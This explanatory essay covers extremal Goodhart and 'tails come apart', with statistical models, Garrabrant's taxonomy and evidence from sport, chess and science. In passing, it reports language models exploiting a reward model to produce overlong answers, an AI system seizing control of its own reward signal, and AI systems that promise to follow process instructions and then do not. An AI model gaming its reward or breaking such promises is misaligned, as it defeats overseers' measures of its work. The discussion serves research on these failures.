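# Extremal Goodhart: why proxies fail outside the range where they were tested

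## Proxies, goals and the observed range

In extremal Goodhart, someone uses a measure in place of something harder to observe and looks for cases that score very high on it, but the cases they find are so unlike the familiar ones that a high score no longer means what it used to. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control things. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The label "extremal" came from AI safety researchers, but the failure also occurs in medicine and engineering.

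A basketball team wants skill, and height is a proxy for it that a scout can see. The two are correlated. *Relative Age Effects in Basketball* gives the average height of men in the National Basketball Association as 6 ft 6 in, compared with 5 ft 9 in for American men overall. Height helps because a tall player's shot has less far to travel, he starts nearer to the rebound, and he can reach up and block shorter opponents. *Body Height of Elite Basketball Players* concludes that height seems to play the major role in performance at every position, but that among centres, whom teams typically choose for their height, the better players are the ones with more knowledge and skill.

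A scout who measured only height would therefore do much better than chance. But if he always preferred the taller man, he would rank Robert Wadlow of Alton, Illinois, above everyone else. Wadlow, the tallest man on record, stood 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m) at his last measurement, in June 1940. According to the Guinness World Records profile *Robert Wadlow*, he had no sensation in his feet and needed leg braces to walk. He died eighteen days after that measurement, at 22, and Guinness World Records' *Tallest man ever* gives the cause as a septic blister from a poorly fitted brace. His height came from an overactive pituitary gland, which is not the usual cause of height in basketball players.

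The goal is what the chooser wants, and it is often hard or impossible to measure directly. The proxy is what the chooser measures instead. For the scout, the goal is skill and the proxy is height. An optimizer is any person, procedure or program that searches for high proxy values. The scout is one, and so are a company screening thousands of compounds for a promising drug and the algorithm that trains a chatbot to earn high ratings.

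A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together in a particular set of cases. For height and basketball, those cases are people who have played, few of them much taller than seven and a half feet. They make up the observed range, which is the set of cases and values in which anyone has seen the link between proxy and goal. Wadlow's height is more than a foot outside that range. Adding him to a table of ten thousand ordinary men would barely change the correlation, because he would be only one row. A strong correlation can therefore coexist with a very bad result at the highest proxy values, which is where the data are thinnest and where an optimizer pushes the proxy.

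*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal in a reference distribution (roughly, the observed range) does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected goal value. It adds that this does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always lowers the goal value.

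Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to fit a model or learn a rule and the cases to which it is later applied. It can happen without any optimization, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and a diagnostic program trained on the old scanner's images begins to make mistakes. Searching for high proxy values also causes a shift, because the highest-scoring cases are unusual. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from language models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a model trained to score answers may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. A system trained against those scores will then produce answers longer than any the scoring model was trained on, at lengths where extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues report seeing such overlong answers in practice.

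### Garrabrant's four types

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the terminology in his 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), he proposed "(at least) four" mechanisms by which proxies break under optimization. Bloom and Nesov reproduce his definitions in *Goodhart's Law*. The extremal type arises because the worlds that produce extreme proxy values may be "very different from the ordinary worlds" where people first saw that the proxy and goal were correlated.

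"Worlds" is the right word there because a man who is 8 ft 11 in tall differs from ordinary men in more than height. Whatever made him so tall has also changed other things about him, and some of those matter for the goal.

Garrabrant describes three other types. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal, so part of the winners' scores comes from luck or noise. In causal Goodhart, the proxy does not itself cause the goal, so forcing the proxy up may leave the goal where it was, as when somebody carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, rewarding a proxy gives other people, with aims of their own, a reason to tie those aims to the proxy and so destroy its link with the goal.

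Sugar is the other stock example of the extremal type. A liking for sweet things served human health when sugar was scarce, because the sweetest food available was likely to be ripe fruit. Sweetness was a decent proxy for nourishment over the range of foods that existed. People then sought more of it and learned to refine sugar, which they can now eat in quantities that their ancestors could not have found. The liking has not changed, but maximizing sweetness now damages health, and a person who stops at a moderate amount does better. In the basketball case, Wadlow's extreme height resulted from an illness, and a scout might have found him by chance, whereas people created the foods on which sweetness fails as a proxy by seeking sweetness.

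### Telling the extremal type from the regressional

In both regressional and extremal failures, the option with the highest proxy score disappoints, and it is hard to tell from a single case which failure occurred. Garrabrant separates them by imagining that the proxy and goal follow a multivariate normal distribution. Each then has a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line with the same scatter around it at every value, however extreme. Because this relation never changes, the extremal failure cannot occur, but the regressional one still can.

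The arithmetic is short. Let the proxy M equal the goal G plus independent noise Z that averages zero, with G and Z both normal, and let μ be the average of G. Gao and colleagues give the expected goal for a case that scores m:

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If goal and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. Candidates who score 40 points above average on a test will then, on average, be 20 points above average in ability, and those who score 30 above will be 15 above. The scores overstate ability by an average of 20 points in the first group and 15 in the second, but the higher scorer is still the one to hire.

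The distinction between regressional and extremal failure therefore affects which candidate to choose. Under well-behaved regressional failure, the highest scorer is still the best bet, though probably not the best candidate. This is known as "tails come apart": the highest cases on one variable tend not to be the highest on a correlated one. In Garrabrant's basketball example, the best player may be only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. But a coach who knows only height should still pick the seven-footer over a random man of 6 ft 3 in. Under extremal failure, the top scorer may be worse than a middling one, and more searching makes the choice worse. Between Wadlow and a random man of 6 ft 6 in, for example, the coach should pick the shorter man.

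Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a chooser can remove regressional disappointment by shrinking each estimate towards the typical value, as the formula above does. This stops the chooser from expecting too much, but does not necessarily find a better candidate. The same Bayesian correction would in principle deal with extremal failure too, provided the chooser's prior beliefs covered what might go wrong in the unfamiliar region. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that one can count on this, because the proposals that reach the top are the ones that look good under those beliefs. They compare regressional failure to interpolation, which is estimating between known points, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which is estimating beyond them.

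They also think the types tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a trial with mild selection will give a fair idea of the regressional loss but may give no sign of the extremal one. A chooser who suspects extremal failure has reason to measure the goal itself among the high scorers, or to stop short of the maximum, as a quantilizer does by picking at random from the top fraction of ordinary options.

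The phrase "best bet" needs qualifying because it depends on the bell curve. In *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, an essay that later became a conference paper, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa keep the noise independent of the goal but let it be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. If the noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal rises under light selection, then falls, and under extreme selection returns to the average for a random pick, because nearly all the top scorers are there due to a huge error. It cannot fall below that average as long as the noise is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction between a weak law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and a strong law, where it does harm. They prove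 that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law holds.

A goal score that rises and then falls as optimization against the proxy continues does not by itself prove that the failure is extremal. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments where a second, larger scoring model served as the goal. They concluded that either the noise broke the normal assumptions or some other type of failure was involved, and they expected the extremal type to be mainly responsible.

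The two explanations differ on whether the error keeps the same character everywhere. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay thought independence implausible for most cases people worry about. In the reviewer's example, a smile on a human-looking face ordinarily indicates a happy human, but it indicates nothing in a world where lifelike dummies far outnumber people. This error depends on the region the optimizer has entered, so independent noise describes it poorly. Thomas and Kwa largely agree. They chose to model the regressional type but say they consider the extremal type more important overall.

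### Two subtypes, and some disputes

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expanded the blog post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and split the extremal type in two. In model insufficiency, the fitted relationship is nearly right in the observed range but has the wrong form beyond it, either because there were too few observations or because someone preferred a simpler measure. In regime change, the fitted relationship may be entirely correct for the observed range, but a different process links proxy and goal once the proxy passes some value. Both can arise just from selecting cases above some threshold, without the chooser changing anything in the world. This distinguishes them from causal failure, in which the chooser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.

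Researchers disagree about how cleanly the four types can be separated, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say the types often occur together. A mistake about causes can produce an extremal failure if the chooser selects among existing cases rather than intervening. An adversary can do damage by steering the chooser into an extreme region, which makes the failure both adversarial and extremal. Gao and colleagues treat the causal type as a generalization of the regressional type. Demski and Garrabrant cannot decide whether an AI system seizing control of its own reward signal is extremal, causal, "a fifth, or something all its own".

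*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises a sharper objection, arguing that the regressional type is not an instance of Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average all the way up, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse among the tallest. The objection has force, since Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship, and in the normal model the relationship holds at every value. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then do not, instead applies "regressional" to a correlation that breaks at the optimum, which is closer to what Garrabrant meant by extremal. Because usage varies, it helps to check which behaviour a writer means by either word.

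The same critic complained that the adversarial type is too broad. The critic also objected that Garrabrant defines it by agents but defines the regressional and extremal types by statistics, so nobody can show that the list is complete or that its types don't overlap. David Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had stated that the adversarial type needed more work. He had since come to think that every failure among several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

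In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes a new typology that sorts failures by whether the chooser was wrong about which things cause which, the form of the relationship between them, or the distribution of the random part. Model insufficiency and regime change would both count as errors about form, and an unsuspected heavy tail as an error about randomness. This puts the two explanations for a downturn like the one Gao and colleagues saw under different headings, but it doesn't offer a new way to tell them apart for a chooser who can see only the curve.

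## Why the top scorer on one measure is rarely the top scorer on another

The phrase "tails come apart" comes from *Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 essay by Gregory Lewis on the forum LessWrong. In one of his examples, good tennis players serve fast, but the players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best of their time.

Lewis first considered whether too much of a good thing might do harm. Very tall men might be less agile, or a player who works too hard on his serve might neglect the rest of his game. He guessed that such hidden drawbacks are common. A relationship that reverses because of them would be a case of extremal Goodhart. But he saw the same divergence almost everywhere (the tallest people aren't the heaviest, and the smartest parents don't have the smartest children). It would be odd if every such pair had a hidden drawback, so he looked for an explanation that doesn't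 require one.

### The ellipse and the two-factor model

On a scatter plot with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical axis, each person is a dot. For many correlated pairs of measures, the dots form a tilted ellipse, which is narrow if the correlation is strong and nearly round if it is weak. An ellipse has rounded ends, so its rightmost point is lower than its top. The top scorer on the proxy is the dot furthest to the right, and people who do better on the goal can appear above it and to its left.

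One commenter objected that this picture describes the pattern without explaining it. The pattern occurs because other things also affect the goal, which Lewis shows with a toy model of wealth. In the model, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally, are independent, and each follow a bell curve. Extra intelligence always increases wealth.

A standard deviation (SD) measures how far values typically fall from the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 44 is above +2 SD, one in 740 is above +3, and one in 32,000 is above +4. Lewis imagines 10 people at +4 SD in intelligence and about 500 at +3, with intelligence independent of conscientiousness. Both groups are therefore average in conscientiousness. Probably none of the 10 will be above +2 SD in conscientiousness, but about 11 of the 500 will be.

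Let wealth be the sum of the two scores. The +4 group is then richer on average, with 4 points to the +3 group's 3. But the most conscientious of the 10 people at +4 will typically score about +1.5, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 people at +3 will typically score about +3.0, for a total of 6.0. The highest total doesn't keep rising as the groups get larger. At +2 there would be about 7,000 people, and the richest would have about 5.8.

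The richest person is therefore likely to be high on both traits but not the highest on either. Another commenter on Lewis's essay made the same point with height and agility. The chance that someone is more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above average on both is about 5 in 10,000, while the chance of being more than 3 SD above average on a specified trait and more than 1 SD above on the other is about 2 in 10,000.

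A third commenter compared the best 10 basketball players among the 1,000 tallest Americans of playing age with the best 10 among the next 100,000 tallest. The second pool is about four inches shorter on average but a hundred times larger, and he estimated that the two teams would be about equally good.

### The calculation for two normal variables

Let X be the proxy and Y the goal, both normal and both measured in SDs from their averages, with correlation r. Then Y can be written as

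Y = r × X + √(1 − r²) × E

where E stands for everything else that affects Y, and is itself a standard normal variable independent of X. For people who all have the same proxy value x, the first term is fixed and only E varies. So:

- the expected value of Y is r × x
- the spread (SD) of Y around that value is √(1 − r²)

If X and Y correlate at r = 0.5, someone at +4 SD on X has an expected Y of +2 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around that value. About 1% of such people reach +4 on Y, which is 2.3 of these smaller standard deviations above their expected score. This rate is still more than 300 times the rate in the whole population. With r = 0.71, the expected Y is +2.8, the standard deviation around it is 0.70, and about 5% reach +4.

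In the second case, Lewis's wealth model, intelligence accounts for half the variance in wealth, so the correlation is the square root of one half, or 0.71. A person at +4 in intelligence should therefore expect to be at +2.8 in wealth.

Lewis's essay treats each variable as an arrow in a space with one dimension per person, and mistakenly states that R-squared, the share of variance that one variable accounts for in the other, is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is r (once each variable's average has been subtracted), and R-squared is its square. His example uses an angle of sixty degrees, whose cosine is 0.5, and he correctly gets from +4 on one variable to an expected +2 on the other. But when r is 0.5, one variable accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other, not half, as he says. His argument still holds, but the error makes the effect look larger than it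 is for a given R-squared.

The straight line that gives the expected goal for each proxy value has slope r and passes through the ellipse's rightmost point. Thomas and Kwa point out that people tend to expect the line to follow the ellipse's steeper long axis, so they expect too much from a high score. But each additional SD on the proxy still adds r SDs to the goal on average, whether the score is +1 or +5. "The proxy is inefficient, but it's not doomed," they write. If r = 0.5, a person at +4 on the proxy will be better on the goal than a person at +3 about 66% of the time.

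### What happens as the search gets larger

An optimizer that looks at more candidates finds higher proxy values. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern, 2016) gives several methods for computing m, the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. Among n candidates, the best on the goal has an average goal value of m, and the top scorer on the proxy has an average goal value of r × m. The difference, (1 − r) × m, is the regret, which is the average goal value lost by choosing the top proxy scorer instead of the best candidate.

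| Candidates | Best goal value available | Goal value of top scorer, r = 0.5 | Regret, r = 0.5 | Goal value of top scorer, r = 0.71 | Regret, r = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.78 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.94 |

As the pool grows, the chosen candidate's value rises, and so does the regret, which is the gap between that candidate and the best one in the pool. A company that screens 1,000 applicants instead of 100 will, on average, hire someone better but fall further short of the best applicant. The larger gap is not a reason to screen fewer applicants, because the hire is still better.

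The chance of picking the best candidate falls as the number of candidates grows. With two candidates and a correlation of r, it is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or two in three when r = 0.5. In Gwern's simulations with r = 0.25, the chance is 58% with two candidates, 18% with ten and 11% with twenty. To keep the chance at one half, the correlation has to be about 0.78 with ten candidates and 0.91 with a hundred.

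The chance of finding the single best candidate goes to zero as the number of candidates, n, grows, but more slowly than 1/n, the chance for a random pick. In the simulations with r = 0.25, the proxy does 1.2 times as well as a random pick among two candidates, 1.8 times as well among ten and 2.2 times as well among twenty, so by this measure its advantage over guessing grows. Gwern instead says the chance approaches 1/n, and cites a 1960 proof by Sibuya that the two maxima become independent as n grows.

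Gwern concludes that, whatever the rate, two imperfectly correlated measures will have different top scorers if the pool is large enough. So the tallest player not being the best player is no evidence that height doesn't matter. Demanding a candidate who is first on several measures at once is also a poor idea, because the best all-rounder will rarely be first on any of them.

### Tails that hold together

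These results depend on the normal distribution as well as on the correlation. The tail dependence coefficient measures how far two variables share their extremes. For the upper tail it is

λ = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(Y is above its q-quantile | X is above its q-quantile)

The q-quantile is the value that a share q of cases fall below, so for q = 0.99 the expression gives the share of cases in the top 1% on X that are also in the top 1% on Y. The coefficient is the limit of that share as the size of the top group shrinks towards zero.

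If the proxy and the goal are standardised normal variables with correlation r below 1, a person who scores x on the proxy has an expected goal score of r × x. To be equally extreme on the goal, they must exceed that expected score by (1 − r) × x. The standard deviation around the expected score is √(1 − r²) however large x is, so the number of standard deviations required grows in proportion to x, and the chance of being equally extreme on the goal shrinks towards zero.

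The Student-t distribution is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and the tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. Dividing two correlated normal variables by the same random quantity gives a pair of correlated Student-t variables. When that quantity is close to zero, both variables become very large together. The spread of Y at X = x now grows with x, so the number of spreads above its average that Y needs to reach x levels off at √((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)). The coefficient is twice the probability that a Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds that number. The probability is doubled because either variable may be the more extreme one.

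With r = 0.5 and four degrees of freedom the coefficient is 0.25. The two distributions then compare as follows:

| Top group on X | Share also in the top group on Y, normal | Share also in the top group on Y, Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Top 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The correlation is 0.5 in both columns, so the correlation alone does not determine whether a twentieth or a quarter of the top 0.1% on the proxy are also in the top 0.1% on the goal. A sample of a few hundred ordinary cases would not help much either.

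Two variables reach extreme values together when something large moves both at once. One of Lewis's commenters gave the usual example of financial markets, where sectors whose performance is largely uncorrelated in ordinary times fall together in a crisis. *Tail Dependence of OLS* (Oorschot and Zhou, 2022) proves that when the errors in a regression are heavy-tailed, the estimated coefficients are tail-dependent, because each is a weighted sum of the same errors and one enormous error can distort several coefficients at once.

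Heavy tails are neither sufficient nor necessary for the effect. Two independent heavy-tailed variables have a coefficient of zero, because their extremes coincide only by chance. The coefficient depends only on rank order, so rescaling each Student-t variable to follow a normal distribution would leave the coefficient at 0.25.

The coefficient is zero both in the normal model, where the expected goal rises without limit, and in Thomas and Kwa's case of heavy-tailed noise, where the expected goal eventually sinks back to the average. A coefficient of zero is therefore not by itself a reason to avoid the top scorer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are even negatively correlated among the top proxy values. Deciding whether to keep optimizing requires knowing the expected goal at each proxy value, which the coefficient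 doesn't give.

### Is it just regression to the mean?

Several of Lewis's commenters thought he had rediscovered regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme value on one measure to be less extreme, on average, on another. In the calculation above, this is the step from x to r × x. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* classes the effect Lewis described as regressional, alongside regression to the mean and the winner's curse (the tendency of the highest estimate to be an overestimate). Manheim and Garrabrant give "tails come apart" as another name for regressional Goodhart.

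Others thought that this left out the interesting part, which is that extreme cases are extreme in different ways: the person at the top of one ranking and the person at the top of another are different people. (Scott Alexander later applied this idea to moral concepts.)

The Student-t example partly supports the second group's view. The expected value of Y is r × x, as in the normal model, so the two models have identical regression to the mean. Yet they differ fivefold in how many of the top 0.1% on one variable are in the top 0.1% on the other. Regression to the mean describes the average of a group and doesn't determine who is at the top. The average is all that matters to someone who wants the best expected result from a single pick, but someone who needs a candidate that is outstanding on both measures also has to know about the tails.

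A related disagreement is whether anything "collapses" at the top, as Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect requires. A correlation of 0.5 in the whole population falls to about 0.19 among people above +2 SD on the proxy, but the slope is still 0.5 there and the scatter around the line is unchanged. The correlation is lower because these people differ little on the proxy, so other factors account for more of the differences between them. One of Lewis's commenters observed that the same thing happens in a narrow band in the middle of the range, and concluded that the tails are not special.

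*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that the regressional type is a form of Goodhart's law, and mentions this fall in correlation but doubts that Garrabrant meant it. The critic allows that the type could be worth defining if it covered only losses larger than people would naively expect from a high correlation. Whether a loss counted would then depend partly on people's expectations. Lewis's effect would qualify, since few people would guess that with a correlation of 0.71, only one in twenty of those at +4 on the proxy reaches +4 on the goal.

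One reader of Garrabrant's post thought the effect belonged under extremal Goodhart, because Garrabrant's mathematical example of that type looks much like Lewis's ellipse. Garrabrant takes a cloud of correlated normal points and removes every point outside a large circle. A moderate search for high proxy values finds points that are good on both variables, but a long enough search ends at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is highest and the goal is only average. Garrabrant replied that without the circle, strong optimization only fails to find the point that is best on the goal, whereas with the circle it finds points that are worse on the goal than a moderate search would.

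## Evidence from top performers in sport, chess and science

A youth academy wants future champions but can see only how well children perform now, so it uses youth performance as a proxy for adult performance. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a 2025 review in *Science*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. They found that the top young performers and the top adult performers were nearly 90% different people. Among the very top adults, those with the best peak performance had tended to do worse when young.

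In chess, players who had ranked in the world's top three between April 2015 and March 2024 were on average 48 points stronger at their peak on the Elo rating scale than players who had ranked fourth to tenth. At age 14, the top-three players had been 62 points weaker, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about 59%. World-class athletes likewise had worse results in their teens than national-class athletes. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had a lower citation ranking early in their careers than nominees who never won.

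In the wider population, junior and senior success are positively linked. For athletes who reach an international junior championship, the odds of later reaching a senior one are 49 times those of other athletes.

Extremal Goodhart is one possible explanation when a proxy works in general but reverses at the top, but there are others. Because there are few places at the top and youth performance correlates imperfectly with adult performance, most champions will not have been child stars, even if child stars have the best prospects. How researchers choose a sample can also create a negative correlation that doesn't exist in the population. Youth performance is an example of extremal Goodhart only if the very best children really do worse as adults than children somewhat below them, for example because early specialization lowers the peak they can reach.

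### Why most champions were not child stars

The overlap figure for athletes comes from a meta-analysis that followed successful juniors forward and traced successful adults back. Of the juniors who competed internationally, 18% later did so as adults, and 28% of the adults who competed internationally had done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues divide the number of athletes who competed internationally at both ages by the number who did so at either age, which gives about one in eight. This measure is demanding, because the two groups would still count as 67% different if half of each had also belonged to the other.

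In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the top 1% of young performers and the top 1% of adults would be 93% different by this measure. A figure of nearly 90% is therefore compatible with youth performance being a useful predictor.

There are also too few adult places for all the successful juniors. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two Disparate Populations* that adults from their late teens to their late thirties compete in the same championships. Medallists and finalists from up to about 30 junior championships may therefore be competing for one set of senior medals.

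The computer scientist Alex Dimakis accused the *Science* review of a base-rate fallacy, because children who are not stars vastly outnumber those who are. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally, and 180 of them do so again as adults. If those 180 make up 28% of international adults, about 460 others come from the remaining 99,000. Most international adults were then not international juniors, but a junior international had an 18% chance of competing internationally as an adult, compared with about 0.5% for everyone else. Güllich and colleagues make this point themselves, and say their findings don't conflict with the better prospects of early stars.

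The correlation between junior and senior performance is also weaker for younger children. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance* (Barth, Güllich and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 results from 13,392 athletes and found an overall correlation of 0.148. It was 0.215 for the oldest junior category, usually 17 to 19, and −0.052 for the youngest, usually 11 to 13. One likely reason is that children who reach puberty early have an advantage that later shrinks or disappears.

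### Berkson's paradox

In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey says that height and vertical leap are negatively correlated among elite athletes but uncorrelated in the general population. Height and jumping ability both help volleyball players. People who are neither tall nor good at jumping rarely play competitively, so the short players who remain are mostly good jumpers. This is an example of Berkson's paradox, in which selecting cases by a variable that depends on two traits can make the traits look negatively correlated. Statisticians call such a variable a collider.

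Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised this possibility about the *Science* review, noting that short players do well in today's NBA. Michel Nivard made the objection in more detail, arguing that early and adult performance are positively related in the population but that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association" (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*). Dimakis also cited Berkson's paradox.

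Whether the objection succeeds depends on how people get into the sample. If early and adult performance are both normal and correlate at 0.5 in the population, different rules for choosing the sample give these correlations:

| People in the sample | Correlation between early and adult performance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 1% as adults | 0.18 |
| Top 1% at both ages | 0.11 |
| Top 1% at either age | −0.53 |
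| Top 1% on the sum of the two | −0.55 |

Selecting on adult performance alone weakens the correlation, but in the normal model it can't make a positive correlation negative, and neither can requiring a high score at both ages. The reversal appears when a high score at one age can make up for a low score at the other. A commenter on the blog The Common Reader drew much the same distinction, arguing that researchers can safely start with adult elites and look back, or start with a youth cohort and look forward, but shouldn't combine the two groups to compute a correlation.

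The datasets in the *Science* review differ in this respect:

| Comparison | People included | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, athletes | International juniors followed forward; international adults traced back | Youth level in one direction, adult level in the other |
| Overlap, chess | 77 under-14 players and 26 adults, all ranked in the world top 10 | Youth rank in one direction, adult rank in the other |
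| Overlap, education and salary | People with top test scores, schooling or salaries | Early achievement in one direction, later achievement in the other |
| Athletes' results from 14 to 22 | 508 world-class and 420 national-class adults | Adult level |
| Athletes' practice histories | 812 world-class and 1,496 national-class adults | Adult level |
| Age of entry to talent programmes | 1,361 world-class and 1,633 national-class adults | Adult level and membership of a programme |
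| Chess ratings at 14 | 15 adults ranked 1st to 3rd and 9 ranked 4th to 10th | Adult rank |
| Early citations | 330 Nobel laureates and 1,595 unsuccessful nominees | Nomination |
| Scientists' backgrounds | Nobel laureates and winners of other high honours | Adult honours |
| Operas | 911 operas by the 59 most renowned opera composers | Lasting fame |
| Runs of high-impact work | Scientists, film directors and artists with careers of 10 years or more | Output and career length |

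The overlap studies select some samples by early performance and others by adult performance, and they report shares rather than a correlation across the combined group, so Berkson's paradox doesn't explain those shares. Most of the comparisons behind the negative link select people by adult performance, so the simplest version of the critics' argument doesn't explain them either.

Selection effects may apply to some of this evidence. In *Effects of Early Talent Promotion on Junior and Senior Performance*, the source of the figures on talent programmes, every athlete had belonged to a federation squad or a youth academy at some age. Either early or later success could get an athlete in. How much this matters depends on how many national-class adults never joined a programme. Nobel nominations could work in a similar way if an early reputation helps a scientist get nominated for less striking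 later work.

Güllich and colleagues anticipated two other statistical objections: that performance varies too little at the top to show its usual correlations, and that extreme performers regress to the mean. They answered that neither is consistent with a negative association. This is true under the normal model, where both effects can shrink a positive correlation but not reverse it. Barth and colleagues also found no sign that a narrower range of performance lowered the correlation. The correlation was 0.178 in samples of only national and international athletes and 0.081 in samples that included regional athletes, though the difference was not statistically significant. The main text of the *Science* review doesn't discuss Berkson's paradox.

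The chess result could be due to chance. If youth and adult strength correlate at 0.5 among all players, the correlation among the top one in a million adults would be about 0.11. A sample of 24 would then show a negative correlation about three times in ten. The athlete samples are much larger, and chance is a poor explanation for their results.

### A reversal without harm

The normal model assumes that the scatter is the same for every child. If it isn't, selecting on adult level alone can reverse the comparison. Suppose child stars are more predictable. On some scale of adult performance, national class begins at 3 and world class at 4. Child stars average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and other children average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.2.

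| | Child stars | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Reach at least national class | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| Reach world class | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| World-class share of those who reach national class | 2.8% | 6.9% |

The academy should pick child stars because they are five times as likely as other children to become world-class. This holds even though researchers who compared world-class with national-class adults would find fewer former stars in the world-class group, and might conclude that early success is a handicap.

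*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, uses simulations and longitudinal data from chess and athletics to argue more broadly that selection alone can weaken or reverse predictors of success. It finds that the patterns depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define "elite". It also warns that selection can create misleading trade-offs. If early ability and varied training both help, top adult performers who had less of one will tend to have had more of the other, even if neither interferes with the other. This happens when researchers select on adult success alone, so looking back from adult elites is less safe than the commenter on The Common Reader suggested.

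### Does early specialization lower the peak?

The main evidence for a real reversal is how people practised. World-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less, and practised other sports more. On average, they had taken part in two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Juniors showed the opposite pattern, and the better performers had specialized more.

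Results were similar in other fields. World-class performers had practised more outside their main discipline than those just below them, by 0.51 standard deviations in athletics, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. The music figure comes from operas, which were more successful when their composers had written more works across all genres but fewer in the same genre.

Güllich and colleagues suggest three ways varied practice could help. Children who try several disciplines may find one that suits them better. They may become better at learning because they have met more kinds of tasks and teaching. They may also avoid burnout, overuse injuries and being stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy.

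If this is right, intensive training in one discipline improves a child's results now but lowers the peak the child can reach later. Academies that take the highest scorers would then select the children whose later peak had been lowered the most. This would be extremal Goodhart, and also causal Goodhart where parents and coaches add the training to win a place. Güllich and colleagues recommend looking for children whose early performance is above average but not at the top.

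Their evidence doesn't establish that such children are the better choice. Most of it comes from looking back at the youth of successful adults, whereas an academy needs to know how well children at each youth level can be expected to perform as adults. The 49-fold odds don't establish it either, because they come from comparing international juniors with all other athletes, not with the juniors just below them. A direct test would follow a whole youth cohort, including those who quit, and check whether adult results get worse once youth performance passes some level. Barth and colleagues come closest to this, with a correlation of −0.052 in the youngest category, but that is barely below zero, and they acknowledge that the studies may have missed successful juniors who left the sport. Even a clear decline would not show that specialization caused it. To show that, researchers would need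 to compare similar children who trained differently, as Güllich and colleagues suggest doing with matched pairs in future work.

Calling champions "slow" can also be misleading. Another commenter on The Common Reader objected to the review's use of the chess player Viswanathan Anand as an example of someone unremarkable when young. Anand played for India's senior team at 15, was national champion at 16 and became a grandmaster at 18. Güllich and colleagues accept that many world-class adults were already better than most of their peers when young, so they report a reversal among people who were nearly all good.

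### When success in one field brings success in another

Extremes can also coincide more often than the normal model predicts. If 100,000 of the world's eight billion people were at the top of each field, and success in one field had no bearing on success in another, we would expect about one person to be at the top of any two given fields and practically nobody to be at the top of three. Arnold Schwarzenegger reached the top of three, as a champion bodybuilder, a leading film actor and governor of California.

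Schwarzenegger's successes were not independent. The 1977 documentary *Pumping Iron* made him famous outside bodybuilding, and his fame and physique helped him get the lead in *Conan the Barbarian*. That led to *The Terminator*, and film stardom later helped him win votes. Sociologists call this pattern, in which each success makes the next one easier, cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. It can produce the tail dependence that the normal distribution lacks. A shared cause such as family wealth could do the same. Schwarzenegger was picked as an example after he became famous, so his case can't show how common either mechanism is.

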